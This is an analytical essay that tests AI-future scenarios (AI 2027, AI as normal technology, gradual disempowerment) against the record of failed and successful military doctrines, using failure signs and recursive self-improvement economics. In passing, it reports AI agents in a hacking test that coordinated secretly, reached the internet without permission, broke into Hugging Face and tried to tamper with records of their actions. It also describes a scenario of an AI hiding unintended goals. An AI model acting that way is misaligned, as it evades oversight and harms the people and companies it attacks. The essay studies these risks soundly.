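Some of the most important claims are about dates after December 2026. Nobody has built the strong AGI that Narayanan and Kapoor say would count against their view. METR's estimate is evidence of a step towards recursive self-improvement, their other warning sign, but people still direct the research. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion remain the most useful to check, and mathematics test scores are not evidence for or against either.

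Both endings of *AI 2027* are also untested, as is Aschenbrenner's prediction that the American government will take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. The threats and lawsuits of 2026 show that the government wants influence over the companies, but fall far short of a national project.

Events up to December 2026 could not have disproved most of the gradual disempowerment theory, because Kulveit and colleagues gave no dates or thresholds. Some events fit the theory, such as companies avoiding new hires and programmers turning down paid work because it meant working without AI. But the theory is about people losing influence, and programmers who dislike working without a tool have not lost any influence over their employers or their government.

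Better evidence would have to come from the measures that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. Labour's share of GDP, which economists already track, would be a reasonable place to start, though separating AI's effect from other changes would take years. No comparable statistics exist for the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

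## Failure signs that the military doctrines and the AI stories share

Nobody can yet check the three AI stories' predictions for 2027 and later, but readers can check whether the stories make the same mistakes as the failed doctrines. A *failure sign* is a feature that recurs in failed doctrines and that readers can look for in other stories about the future. The six signs below are this reference's synthesis of the military cases, from the Pentomic division to the war on Iran. A sign is a reason to check a story more carefully, but it doesn't prove the story wrong. For example, precision bombs worked even though their advocates were often overconfident.

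In the table, *present* means that a story's main conclusion depends on the mistake. *Partial* means that only part of the story depends on it, or that the story's authors have only partly answered the objection.

| Failure sign | A military example | Intelligence explosion | Normal technology | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps between capability and outcome | Faster targeting would make the enemy collapse | Partial | Partial | Present |
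| Opponents who stand still | Only the United States would have small nuclear weapons in quantity | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Evidence from easy conditions | Mock air battles as proof of a general theory of war | Present | Partial | Absent |
| An idea that fits any result | "Hybrid warfare" as a label for almost any hostile act | Absent | Present | Present |
| Lost caveats | A tentative hypothesis as a yardstick for budgets | Present | Present | Absent |
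| Institutions that buy one future | Army vehicles designed around software that nobody could write | Partial | Partial | Absent |

### Skipped steps between capability and outcome

Cebrowski and Garstka had good evidence that a network improves information and much weaker evidence for each later step towards a paralysed enemy. The probability of such a chain falls quickly as steps are added. If a story needs five independent things to happen and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The story is then about twice as likely to be wrong as right, even though each step is likely.

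The darker ending of *AI 2027* has at least five steps. AI takes over coding, then learns to choose good experiments. Progress speeds up many times over, although chips remain scarce. The resulting system has goals its makers did not intend, and hides them. Finally, people give it enough power to act on those goals.

The 33 per cent is a fair estimate only if the steps are independent and no other route leads to that ending. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. Such a scenario describes one likely path, and others may lead to the same ending. If another route leads there in a quarter of the cases where this one fails, the total rises from 33 to about 50 per cent (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.25).

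The steps may also be correlated. An AI that can do all of a company's coding is more likely than today's systems to become good at choosing experiments. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance, and success raises each of the other four to 95 per cent, all five happen about 65 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.95⁴). But success in the earlier steps could also make the last one less likely, because clear signs that AI was running out of control might frighten governments into acting. The multiplication is best used as a check on confidence, because the result depends so much on assumptions that nobody can measure.

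*AI 2027* describes the steps inside the AI company in unusual detail and those outside it more briefly. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Michael Horowitz and another defence analyst, includes a warning about two assumptions behind such stories. One is that artificial general intelligence arrives at a single moment and immediately solves problems that people had failed to solve. The other is that governments adopt a technology as soon as the technical breakthrough happens, which the history of military innovation contradicts. *AI 2027* does give a reason for quick adoption, since fear of China pushes the officials in the story to hurry. In 2026 American officials did hurry AI into military use, though they also blacklisted one of its leading suppliers.

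Kokotajlo's earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), shows the same strength and weakness. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way and that Kokotajlo has conceded this.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that the chain from developing AI to deploying it is long. They hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, so the steps in between give society many chances to steer. This is persuasive about the economy, but less so about safety, because society may not use those chances. American governments have had decades to modernise air traffic control and still have not finished. A company can also use a powerful system internally before anyone else deploys it, and *AI 2027* places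 the danger there.

In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues argue for each step from companies replacing workers to the possible extinction of humanity, but they offer little evidence for the later steps. Much of their support consists of analogies, such as the one to oil states, and the step from lost influence to extinction has the least support.

### Opponents who stand still

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) discusses the *fallacy of the last move*, the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage. Its main example is the MIRV, a device that lets a single missile strike several widely separated targets. American officials of the early 1970s expected their lead in miniaturising warheads to last a generation, but the Soviet Union soon built MIRVs too and put them on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. The technology worked,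 but it left the United States less safe, because each side could now destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own and so had a reason to strike first in a crisis.

A decisive strategic advantage in AI would be a last move that rivals cannot answer. The best argument that one is possible is the speed of AI progress. The Soviet Union had years to answer the MIRV. In *AI 2027*, algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as normal in autumn 2027, so a two-month lead is worth 100 months of ordinary progress. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, the same lead is worth four months. Rivals therefore have until the intelligence explosion is well under way to catch up, and so far they have done so by copying and hard work. The leading American companies are close together, and the best freely downloadable models are only months behind.

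*AI 2027* covers theft more fully than any other countermove, and the Chinese rival in its story keeps adapting. Aschenbrenner's version comes much closer to the fallacy, because it relies on better secrecy to keep other countries behind.

Regulation and public resistance get less attention. Lifland and colleagues state that their forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption is a sensible way to isolate a technical question, but anyone who quotes the dates as plain predictions is assuming that neither regulation nor public resistance will slow companies down. Calls for a slowdown were already loud in the autumn of 2026, a year before the fictional committee votes.

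In the normal-technology story, attackers and defenders both adapt because both have AI, but the barriers that slow adoption stay fixed. Barriers such as professional codes, liability law and safety rules last only as long as people defend them, and companies that sell AI have a strong incentive to get round them. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that AI companies accept how hard adoption is. They are probably right, but the companies are also adapting to get past the obstacles, as an opponent would. A determined leader can remove a barrier quickly, as when the Pentagon dissolved its new programme for reducing civilian deaths.

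Kulveit and colleagues explain well why a company or country that resists alone will lose to competitors, but they are less convincing on why others would not join it. Their theory begins with people who still have votes, wages and jobs that others depend on. If people can see that they are losing these advantages, they have a strong reason to use them early, as unions and voters have sometimes done.

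### Evidence from easy conditions

The F-15 trials of Link 16 took place in an otherwise empty sky, against opponents who could not change their equipment. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition fought an army that parked its tanks behind sand berms. Both results were real, but people applied them to much harder wars.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) explains why AI in particular might do well in easy conditions and disappoint in hard ones. Jon Lindsay, who studies how armies use information technology, treats the AI of 2023 as a cheap way of making predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as whether it will rain or whether a shape in a photograph is a lorry. Predictions have to be combined with data to predict from and judgement about what matters, such as how much someone minds getting wet. As prediction becomes cheaper, data and judgement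 become more valuable.

A ride-hailing company has standard maps, records of a great many trips and a clear aim, so software can choose the route and send the bill while a human driver handles the crowded streets. Its success also depends on institutions that people rarely notice, such as shared technical standards and enforceable contracts, and on customers who mostly behave as expected.

War removes these supports. Lindsay goes through eight conditions for successful automation that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up, and finds nearly all of them hard to meet in combat. For example, a task should have clear goals and quick feedback, but governments and generals argue about what a war is for. There should be large sets of past examples, but wars are rare and differ from one another. What the machine learns should not change quickly, but an enemy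 changes on purpose. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates hope, this condition becomes even harder to meet. Tolerance for error is easier to find in war, though not in a hostage rescue or a nuclear crisis.

The computer scientist David Parnas made an earlier version of this argument in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. He objected that the software would have to work the first time, that nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and that the enemy could change how its missiles looked on the day of an attack. According to Lin, the programme spent tens of billions of dollars and never deployed a defensive weapon.

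Lindsay also predicted that opponents of an army that relies on AI would corrupt its data, move the fighting to places its software was not trained for, prolong the war and attack civilians. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz three years later fits this prediction fairly well.

The examples Lin collected mostly follow the pattern. An American system called PANDA predicts part failures in more than 3,000 military aircraft, an orderly task with good records. An experimental program for recognising missiles learned from images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time and reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. A squad of marines got past another system by hiding under cardboard boxes and somersaulting for more than 300 metres. But a radar warning receiver that uses AI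 to identify threats has outperformed older ones on a fighter aircraft, so some combat tasks are orderly enough for AI to work well.

Some of Lindsay's article has aged badly. He wrote that war "at machine speed" was ten years away and always would be, but within three years American forces were using AI to match weapons to targets. AI systems now carry out long tasks, which "prediction" describes poorly. His point about data has held up better. The false label on the school at Minab came from an old database, and the correction was in a tool that wasn't linked to it.

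AI benchmarks resemble a test range. The question is fixed, a computer scores the answer immediately, and nobody is trying to make the system fail. The intelligence explosion story relies heavily on benchmarks, and Kokotajlo and colleagues have already had to correct one estimate. The AI Futures Project explained, when discussing its grades, that *AI 2027* overestimated the speed-up from AI in early 2025 because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

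A good reply to this criticism is that AI research is itself orderly, with computers, logs, clear scores and no enemy, so success on coding tests is decent evidence about automating it. The intelligence explosion could therefore begin in the conditions where the evidence is strong. But the main conclusion is about AI that outwits governments, runs economies and designs weapons, and the tests cover very little of that.

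Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence on adoption from messy settings, hospitals and factories, but their evidence on safety comes from easier cases. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they maintain that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this does not even seem particularly hard. So far, however, people have mostly had to control systems that were worse than they were at planning and deception. That experience is useful, but like the 1991 victory over the Iraqi army, it doesn't show how well the same methods would work against a capable opponent.

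Gradual disempowerment does not show this sign because it has hardly any test results, easy or hard.

### An idea that fits any result

By 2021 the term "hybrid warfare" covered so much that no event could count against it. The AI stories have a milder version of this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem "tautological" to the people who hold them. People who think superintelligence is possible find it obvious that self-improving AI will get there, while people who think of AI as a tool find it obvious that someone will have to install it, learn it and write rules for it. Each side then spends its effort explaining why the other doesn't see what seems obvious.

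The remark also applies to the people who made it. They call their thesis a very weak claim and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect it. Their reasoning is sound, because the thesis is about the spread of AI and not the pace of invention. But it also means that the most visible events in the field can't count as evidence for or against their view.

Proponents of the normal-technology view call it "as much a prescription as a prediction" and say that human choices could still bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. If that future arrived, a defender could say that people had ignored the prescription. The normal-technology story often combines forecasts and advice, which need separate tests.

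Their position on self-improving AI has also changed. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the limits on its power lie outside the system. In the joint essay two months later, they accepted that recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they were wrong. The later position is better because evidence could count against it. Strong AGI, their other test, could also count against their view, although they have argued elsewhere that people might not know whether someone had built AGI even after the fact.

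Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for their two predictions about forecasting and persuasion, and for the HAL project, which they want to develop into an early warning system for when AI agents gain the abilities needed to transform particular fields. Neither has much bearing on the central thesis. If AI beat the best human teams at predicting elections next year, one could still say that its effects would spread slowly.

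Gradual disempowerment shows the sign more plainly, because Kulveit and colleagues have set no threshold or date. Almost no level of employment or corporate automation in 2030 would contradict a process defined as gradual. They could fix this fairly easily, for instance by predicting how far labour's share of GDP would fall by a given year if AI reached a given ability.

*AI 2027* is the clear exception. It attached numbers to months, graded its own predictions below 100 per cent and stated what would refute the mechanism. Its forecasters update their dates roughly every quarter and have moved them in both directions, as forecasters should. It would be suspicious if the expected date retreated by a year every year, with the mechanism always about to start. Bostrom's 2014 version of the story had no dates and would have been judged more harshly.

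### Lost caveats

Within four years, Krepinevich's "very tentative" suggestions had become a standard for judging the American armed forces. Each person who passed the idea on had a reason to drop the qualifications, because caveats do not help a budget request.

Something similar happened to *AI 2027*, but faster. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected reports in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a median from the new forecasting model. A forecaster's median can be years later than their most likely year, so this comparison can show a delay even when no forecast has changed. The newspapers had also attributed the default forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's settings. The AI Futures Project quotes the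 Guardian's headline, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's dates had slipped by then. The project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, and it had also chosen the title. As with Galeotti and the "Gerasimov doctrine", the short name reached more people than the notes attached to it.

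Narayanan and Kapoor had the same trouble with the word "normal." Readers took it to mean mundane or predictable, although the essay compared AI to electricity in its second sentence. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have shown what they were arguing against. Interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Some readers apparently took the essay as a prediction that AI would stop improving, which Narayanan and Kapoor had never made.

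Gradual disempowerment has no well-known misreading of this kind. The caveat most likely to be overlooked is its large assumption that AI will become able to replace people in nearly every role.

So far, lost caveats have done less harm in AI than they did in the Pentagon, because newspaper readers with the wrong year in mind have not reorganised army divisions as a result. The harm would grow if a government planned around the year 2027, or around the word "normal", without the caveats.

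### Institutions that buy one future

The last sign concerns how people act on a story. Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that a military can weaken itself by innovating, and is most likely to do so when its commitments have outgrown its resources. Armies are usually warned about changing too slowly. To test this argument about innovation, Kendrick Kuo's doctoral dissertation, *Military Magic*, compares British with German tank forces between the world wars, American naval with air force preparations for strategic bombing before the Korean War, and the US Army's Pentomic division with the division that replaced it.

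The mechanism starts with what Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch", when a service is given more to do and fewer resources. Its officers fear for their country and their own relevance, so they become receptive to a radical proposal that promises much more for less. They read thin evidence generously, dismiss critics and hurry. Because money is short, they fund the new capability by dismantling old ones before they know whether it works. When it fails in war, the old ones are gone and the service has to relearn them while fighting. A service under milder pressure can test an idea for years and keep its existing methods in case it fails.

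British armour is the main case in Kuo's *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021). Kuo argues that the British took up the radical idea that tanks could win battles almost alone, while the Germans added tanks to infantry and artillery tactics they already knew. This reverses the familiar account, in which British generals were too conservative to understand the tank. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, British tanks repeatedly charged hidden German anti-tank guns with little artillery or infantry support. Critics had predicted this before the war.

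The British army improved when it went back to older methods. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein in October 1942, General Bernard Montgomery spent almost two months retraining it in the kind of rehearsed attack, led by artillery and infantry, that it had used in 1918. He told the medical services to expect 13,000 casualties, and the army suffered 13,110 in winning the battle.

Numbers and supplies also helped the British at El Alamein, and Kuo accepts that battles have more than one cause. But the British also had far more equipment than the Germans in the November 1941 offensive, and they still lost tanks at a very high rate. A lack of money does not explain the difference either, because the Germans had less experience with tanks than the British.

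Lin thinks the United States has often had a mismatch between its commitments and its resources. He also gives evidence of wishful thinking. RAND found that managers of Future Combat Systems felt they had to stay positive to motivate people, and a defence secretary argued that missile defence was so desirable that engineers would solve any problem that came up. Advocates of a programme also have reason to be optimistic because a cancelled programme can never prove itself. AI has differed so far, in that the leaders of AI companies had the most to gain from optimism but made more accurate forecasts than most outsiders.

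An army can also fail with AI by changing too little. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) imagines an American military in 2040 that has bought excellent AI but kept its old staffs, divisions and career paths. Its precedent is the Army of the 1990s, where General Gordon Sullivan had a sound vision of digital forces but could not get the institution to change as fast as he wanted. In the companion piece, *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II*, the military does change and creates experimental units, but officers use them to perfect the battles they already had in mind. The precedent there is France between the wars, which had able radar inventors but spread its effort over too many projects and never connected radar to air defence as Britain did.

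These warnings seem to conflict with Kuo's, but both sides object to skipping the work of learning what AI is good for. Jensen and colleagues want armies to form new units and experiment until they know, while Kuo wants them to keep the old units until they know. Both approaches take time and money, and an army in a wicked mismatch has little of either. Kuo, now at George Mason University, also doubts that officers can work out the balance between old and new alone, and says in the Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) that civilians have to take part.

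Outside the military, the closest equivalent is an overstretched institution that buys AI and cuts staff in the same budget. A hospital with more patients and less money might stop training specialists who read scans. A company might stop hiring junior programmers and find years later that nobody can check the code. A tax office might do the same with its inspectors. The AI may work very well in each case. Kuo's question is whether the institution has given up something it would need if the AI failed or an opponent learned to fool it.

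People who expect an intelligence explosion have drawn opposite policy conclusions. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race, and the AI Futures Project wants a pause and a treaty. Both policies are large bets on one future. A pause that proves unnecessary delays the benefits of AI, which is a serious loss, but governments can lift it. A race is harder to undo, because the other side learns that agreements are worthless and a few people may end up in control of the technology.

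Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which is the least risky option because secure hospitals and power grids would be useful in any of the three futures. But they also argue against building up the power to restrict dangerous models, and they admit that if they are wrong, they are likely to be "wrong wholesale". In that case a government would badly need to be able to find and stop a dangerous system, and it could not build that ability in a few weeks. The audits and monitoring for a secret intelligence explosion that they support would provide part of it.

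Kulveit and colleagues come out best, because their main advice is to keep people capable and in charge while AI spreads, much as Kuo wants armies to keep their older skills. They concede that whoever keeps the older skills may fall behind competitors who don't. The British army could recover its artillery methods in two months partly because officers who had fought in 1918 were still serving. A profession that stopped training people for 30 years would have few experienced members left.

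## Where the comparison is weak

All six failure signs come from doctrines that failed. Successful doctrines may have had the same features, so studying only failures is a poor way to learn what causes them.

### Single ideas that worked

Hundley's *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (1999), a RAND study for DARPA, covers successes as well as failures. He counted a change as a revolution in military affairs only if it made a leading force's main skill useless or created a new skill in a new kind of warfare. He thought there had "probably" been as many failed revolutions as successful ones. This is an impression, since nobody keeps a record of failed military ideas, but it makes even odds a reasonable starting point.

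Aircraft carriers are his best example of success. In 1918 Britain had nearly a dozen ships that could carry aircraft, and no other navy had one. The American and Japanese navies overtook it, largely because their crews parked aircraft on the flight deck as well as below it. British crews refuelled and rearmed aircraft below deck, so a first-line British carrier held only 24 to 30 in 1939. American and Japanese carriers were somewhat larger and carried 80 to 100. They could launch bigger attacks and repeat them sooner. In 1942 their carriers fought four major battles, and battleships, whose guns had a range of about 20 miles, no longer decided who controlled the Pacific.

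German armoured warfare also worked, at least from 1939 to 1941, and so did the American precision-weapons programme of the 1970s, which strategists call the *second offset*. In the 1950s the United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. When the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal, American planners turned to guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. The United States never used these against the Soviet army, but it did use them against Iraq's.

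Someone applying the failure signs in advance would have raised several false alarms. Before 1942 the evidence for carriers came mostly from peacetime exercises. The first victory for German armour was over Poland, and the first evidence for guided weapons came from test ranges. All three ideas had evidence from easy conditions, as almost any new idea must in peacetime. The makers of precision weapons also dropped their caveats when they advertised "one target, one bomb", but the weapons succeeded.

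The steps a doctrine's advocates skip are a better guide to whether it will fail. German armour defeated France in weeks, and German leaders assumed that the same method would defeat the Soviet Union. The case for the aircraft carrier depended on far fewer steps, because aircraft only had to find enemy ships and sink them.

Two of the signs are missing from all three successes. None of these ideas would have fit every possible result, because each concerned particular equipment and a particular way of using it. Hundley found that successful revolutions concentrate on a definite "thing" or a short list of things. None of the three forces committed everything to its idea, either. The US Navy kept its battleships, and many admirals doubted the carrier until the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Germany put its tanks into a few divisions while most of its army moved on foot. American engineers fitted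 guidance kits to ordinary bombs. Hundley found that in most past revolutions, armed forces added the new element to the old ones and replaced nothing until the new element had succeeded in battle.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose evidence from easy conditions appears in 90 per cent of failures and 80 per cent of successes. Finding it should raise an estimated chance of failure from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). If institutions commit to a single predicted future in 60 per cent of failures but only 20 per cent of successes, finding this should raise the estimate from 50 to 75 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.8).

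The intelligence explosion story got its worst marks for easy conditions and lost caveats. Successful ideas often share these faults, so they should count for less. Normal technology and gradual disempowerment did badly on fitting any result, a fault the successes did not share, so it should count for more. This does not make either story false, but it makes it harder to tell whether they are. Three successes are a small sample, though, and anyone grading them today knows how they ended.

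Hundley's warnings are better evidence that history can help in advance, because he wrote them before the wars that tested the doctrines. In 1999 he compared the Pentagon's transformation plans with a checklist drawn from earlier revolutions, and found that the plans lacked a definite "thing" and did not challenge any service's main skill. The Pentagon also seemed ready to replace old forces before the new ones had proved themselves in combat, which he said "flies in the face of history". The Army began Future Combat Systems four years later. Hundley had also listed the electromagnetic gun as a failure, because parts of its barrel wore out quickly, sometimes after one shot. The US Navy later spent about $500 million over 15 years on such a gun. It cancelled the programme in 2021, and *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists barrel wear among the reasons.

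Doubting a new weapon can do as much harm as overrating it. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led force with six Maxim machine guns killed about 11,000 opponents and lost 48 soldiers. British officers still thought the machine gun was suited to colonial wars but had no place in a European one. Their reasons were largely social, but a careful analyst could have reached the same conclusion because the evidence came from easy conditions. In September 1914, German machine guns stopped the Allied advance at the river Aisne.

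### A technology more like electricity

Carriers and guided bombs are weapons, while AI is useful for almost anything. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with *general-purpose technologies* such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving for a long time, spread to many uses, and bring their full benefits only when people change other things to suit them. In Ding and Dafoe's theory, a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many separate improvements, and its largest effects come decades after the invention. Much of the benefit comes through civilian industry, which builds the equipment and trains the engineers.

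Electricity is their test case. Many people expected it to produce a war-winning weapon. Richard Gatling, who invented an early machine gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, electrically fired guns and radio. Even Bradley Fiske, who did much to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

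Armed forces were as slow as factories to benefit from electricity. Industry had dynamos in the 1870s, but radar arrived only around the Second World War. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because captains at sea did not want orders from people on land.

Russia shows why civilian industry matters. Its army sponsored electrical research, and its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send officers to study them. But the country had few electrical engineers and bought critical parts abroad. At Tannenberg in 1914 the Russian army had so little signalling equipment and expertise that the Germans could learn its marching orders, and about 100,000 Russians became prisoners.

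To rule out the possibility that Russia was simply backward at everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills, and found Russia's close to Britain's in quality. The comparison is clever but rather thin, because it covers only one technology and two countries, and Russian submarines also suffered from a dependence on German engines.

Ding and Dafoe predict that AI will matter more in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing than in autonomous weapons. They expect a large supply of ordinary AI engineers to help an army more than a few brilliant researchers. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs in deep learning (the method behind modern AI) in the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

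The war with Iran supports them on breadth, since Maven was mainly a system for sorting information and matching weapons to targets. It fits their view of timing less well. They criticised a 2018 article for suggesting that AI might significantly affect military activities in the short to medium term, and eight years later American forces were using it to plan hundreds of strikes a day. But electricity had early military uses too. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. AI in 2026 is about as far from its breakthroughs as radio was in 1904.

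Under this theory, AI can still be compared with the failed doctrines. Ding and Dafoe count the computer as a general-purpose technology, and both the revolution in military affairs and network-centric warfare were largely ideas about computers. Advocates of both doctrines hoped for quick victories from a technology that would spread slowly and in ways they did not expect. Both are therefore closer to AI than the Pentomic division, which its designers built around the atomic bomb.

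The 2050s date is based on the assumption that people set the pace of adoption. Armies that wanted electricity had to wait for new engineering schools and factories, whereas an AI system can write the software that connects it to an old database and explain the result to the staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the resulting dispute, in which people who expect rapid change argue that the slow spread of earlier technologies is no guide to systems that can speed up their own integration.

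They are probably right where the obstacle is technical. Linking the analyst's correction about the school at Minab to the target database was a software task, and AI could make such tasks much quicker. It offers less help with resistance like that of the Navy's captains, who understood radio well enough but disliked what it would do to their authority.

### AI that does AI research

Unlike guided bombs, which played no part in designing better ones, AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that a person can do this without understanding the work.

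People have long used technology to improve technology. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that better computer chips run better software for designing chips. They think AI differs in how much of the work it may take over. As its share grows, each improvement speeds up more of the research behind the next one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop would keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

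- how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, which they put at about 1
- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, which is the least certain
- how strongly AI's capabilities respond to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 on the scale they use

The loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1, so the uncertain number must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. That means a one-point rise in AI's score on an index of many benchmarks would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is around 9 per cent and rising. On these figures, AI speeds up research, but the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips.

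The threshold depends on how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, for which Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.9 the threshold falls to about 8 per cent (1 ÷ (1.9 × 6.5)), so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. They calculate that if AI did all the research and these estimates held, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Shortages of chips for experiments, tasks that AI cannot do, or training runs that last three months or more could prevent this.

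The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters gave AI only an 18 per cent chance of soon making six years' worth of progress in two, even assuming it beat human researchers at month-long projects.

The military cases are a poor guide to how fast AI will improve. The Army's demand for the Future Combat Systems software was not enough to produce it, whereas a company whose AI writes most of its code has better reason to expect that it can develop a capability it lacks. A reader who knew only the military record would probably have been too sceptical about AI's abilities in 2025 and 2026.

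Even so, the acceleration may be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and more slowly at work that needs experience of the physical world. The enthusiasts of the 1990s overlooked this kind of unevenness when they expected other military technologies to improve as fast as computers.

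Faster research also does little to speed up everyone else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that people and institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not get quicker when AI does. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture and inject each dose of vaccine.

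If one state seemed likely to gain a decisive lead, others might also threaten or launch a pre-emptive attack, as Chan and colleagues suggest. They allow that the balance might survive if the technology spread quickly enough.

AI systems may act against the people using them, a problem military planners never had to consider with their own equipment. The colonels of 1957 had poor radios, but they could assume the radios would not work against them deliberately. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents hacking tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

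### Forecasters with one big idea

Transformation doctrines and grand narratives both appeal to people who like to explain a great deal with one idea. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how well such people forecast. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and asked them for predictions inside and outside their fields. By 2003 he had scored more than 82,000 predictions.

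He borrowed two names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Hedgehogs* know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while *foxes* know many small things and distrust grand theories. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the hedgehogs also talked differently, and were more likely to say "moreover" than "however".

According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the foxes did better on two measures. They were better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. They also discriminated better, giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Knowing more about a subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that his main finding was that political experts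 are "pretty seriously overconfident".

Hedgehogs were also slow to change their minds. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives Tetlock's figures for how far people moved their estimates after a surprise, as a share of the change their own stated odds implied. Foxes moved about 59 per cent of the way and hedgehogs 19 per cent. If those odds implied a drop from 80 to 40 per cent, a typical fox would end at about 56 and a typical hedgehog at about 72.

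Superforecasters, whose talent Tetlock's later work had identified, were among the worst in Todd's scoring, and company leaders did much better. This weakens the apparent case for trusting generalists over people with a theory of AI.

A simple rule that the recent past will continue outperformed Tetlock's experts, including the foxes, and more sophisticated statistical models did far better still. This resolves some of the conflict, because recent growth in AI had been exponential and the company leaders' big idea was that it would continue. Forecasters who reasoned that most things change slowly applied a good general rule to an exception.

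The AI record is also much shorter than Tetlock's. Todd covered 18 months, and the test scores, revenues and number of solved mathematics problems in that period mostly rose with the same underlying progress. If progress had stalled, the company leaders would have been wrong about nearly all of these measures at once. They could also see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. No pundit in Tetlock's study had comparable inside knowledge of an election or a war, or control over it.

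So far they have succeeded at forecasting capability and, to some extent, how quickly customers buy. Tetlock's experts answered questions about politics, which are closer to the contest and outcome claims. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was much better on the technology than on its social effects, which suggests that skill at forecasting the first may not transfer to the second. Generalists could still prove better at forecasting what governments, rivals and voters will do about AI, but nobody has yet scored enough such forecasts to know.

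A forecaster can also have one big idea without behaving like a hedgehog. The AI Futures Project firmly believes in an intelligence explosion, yet it has moved its predicted dates both earlier and later. Someone who gives the same forecast after every surprise deserves less trust, even if the last few surprises happened to support their view.
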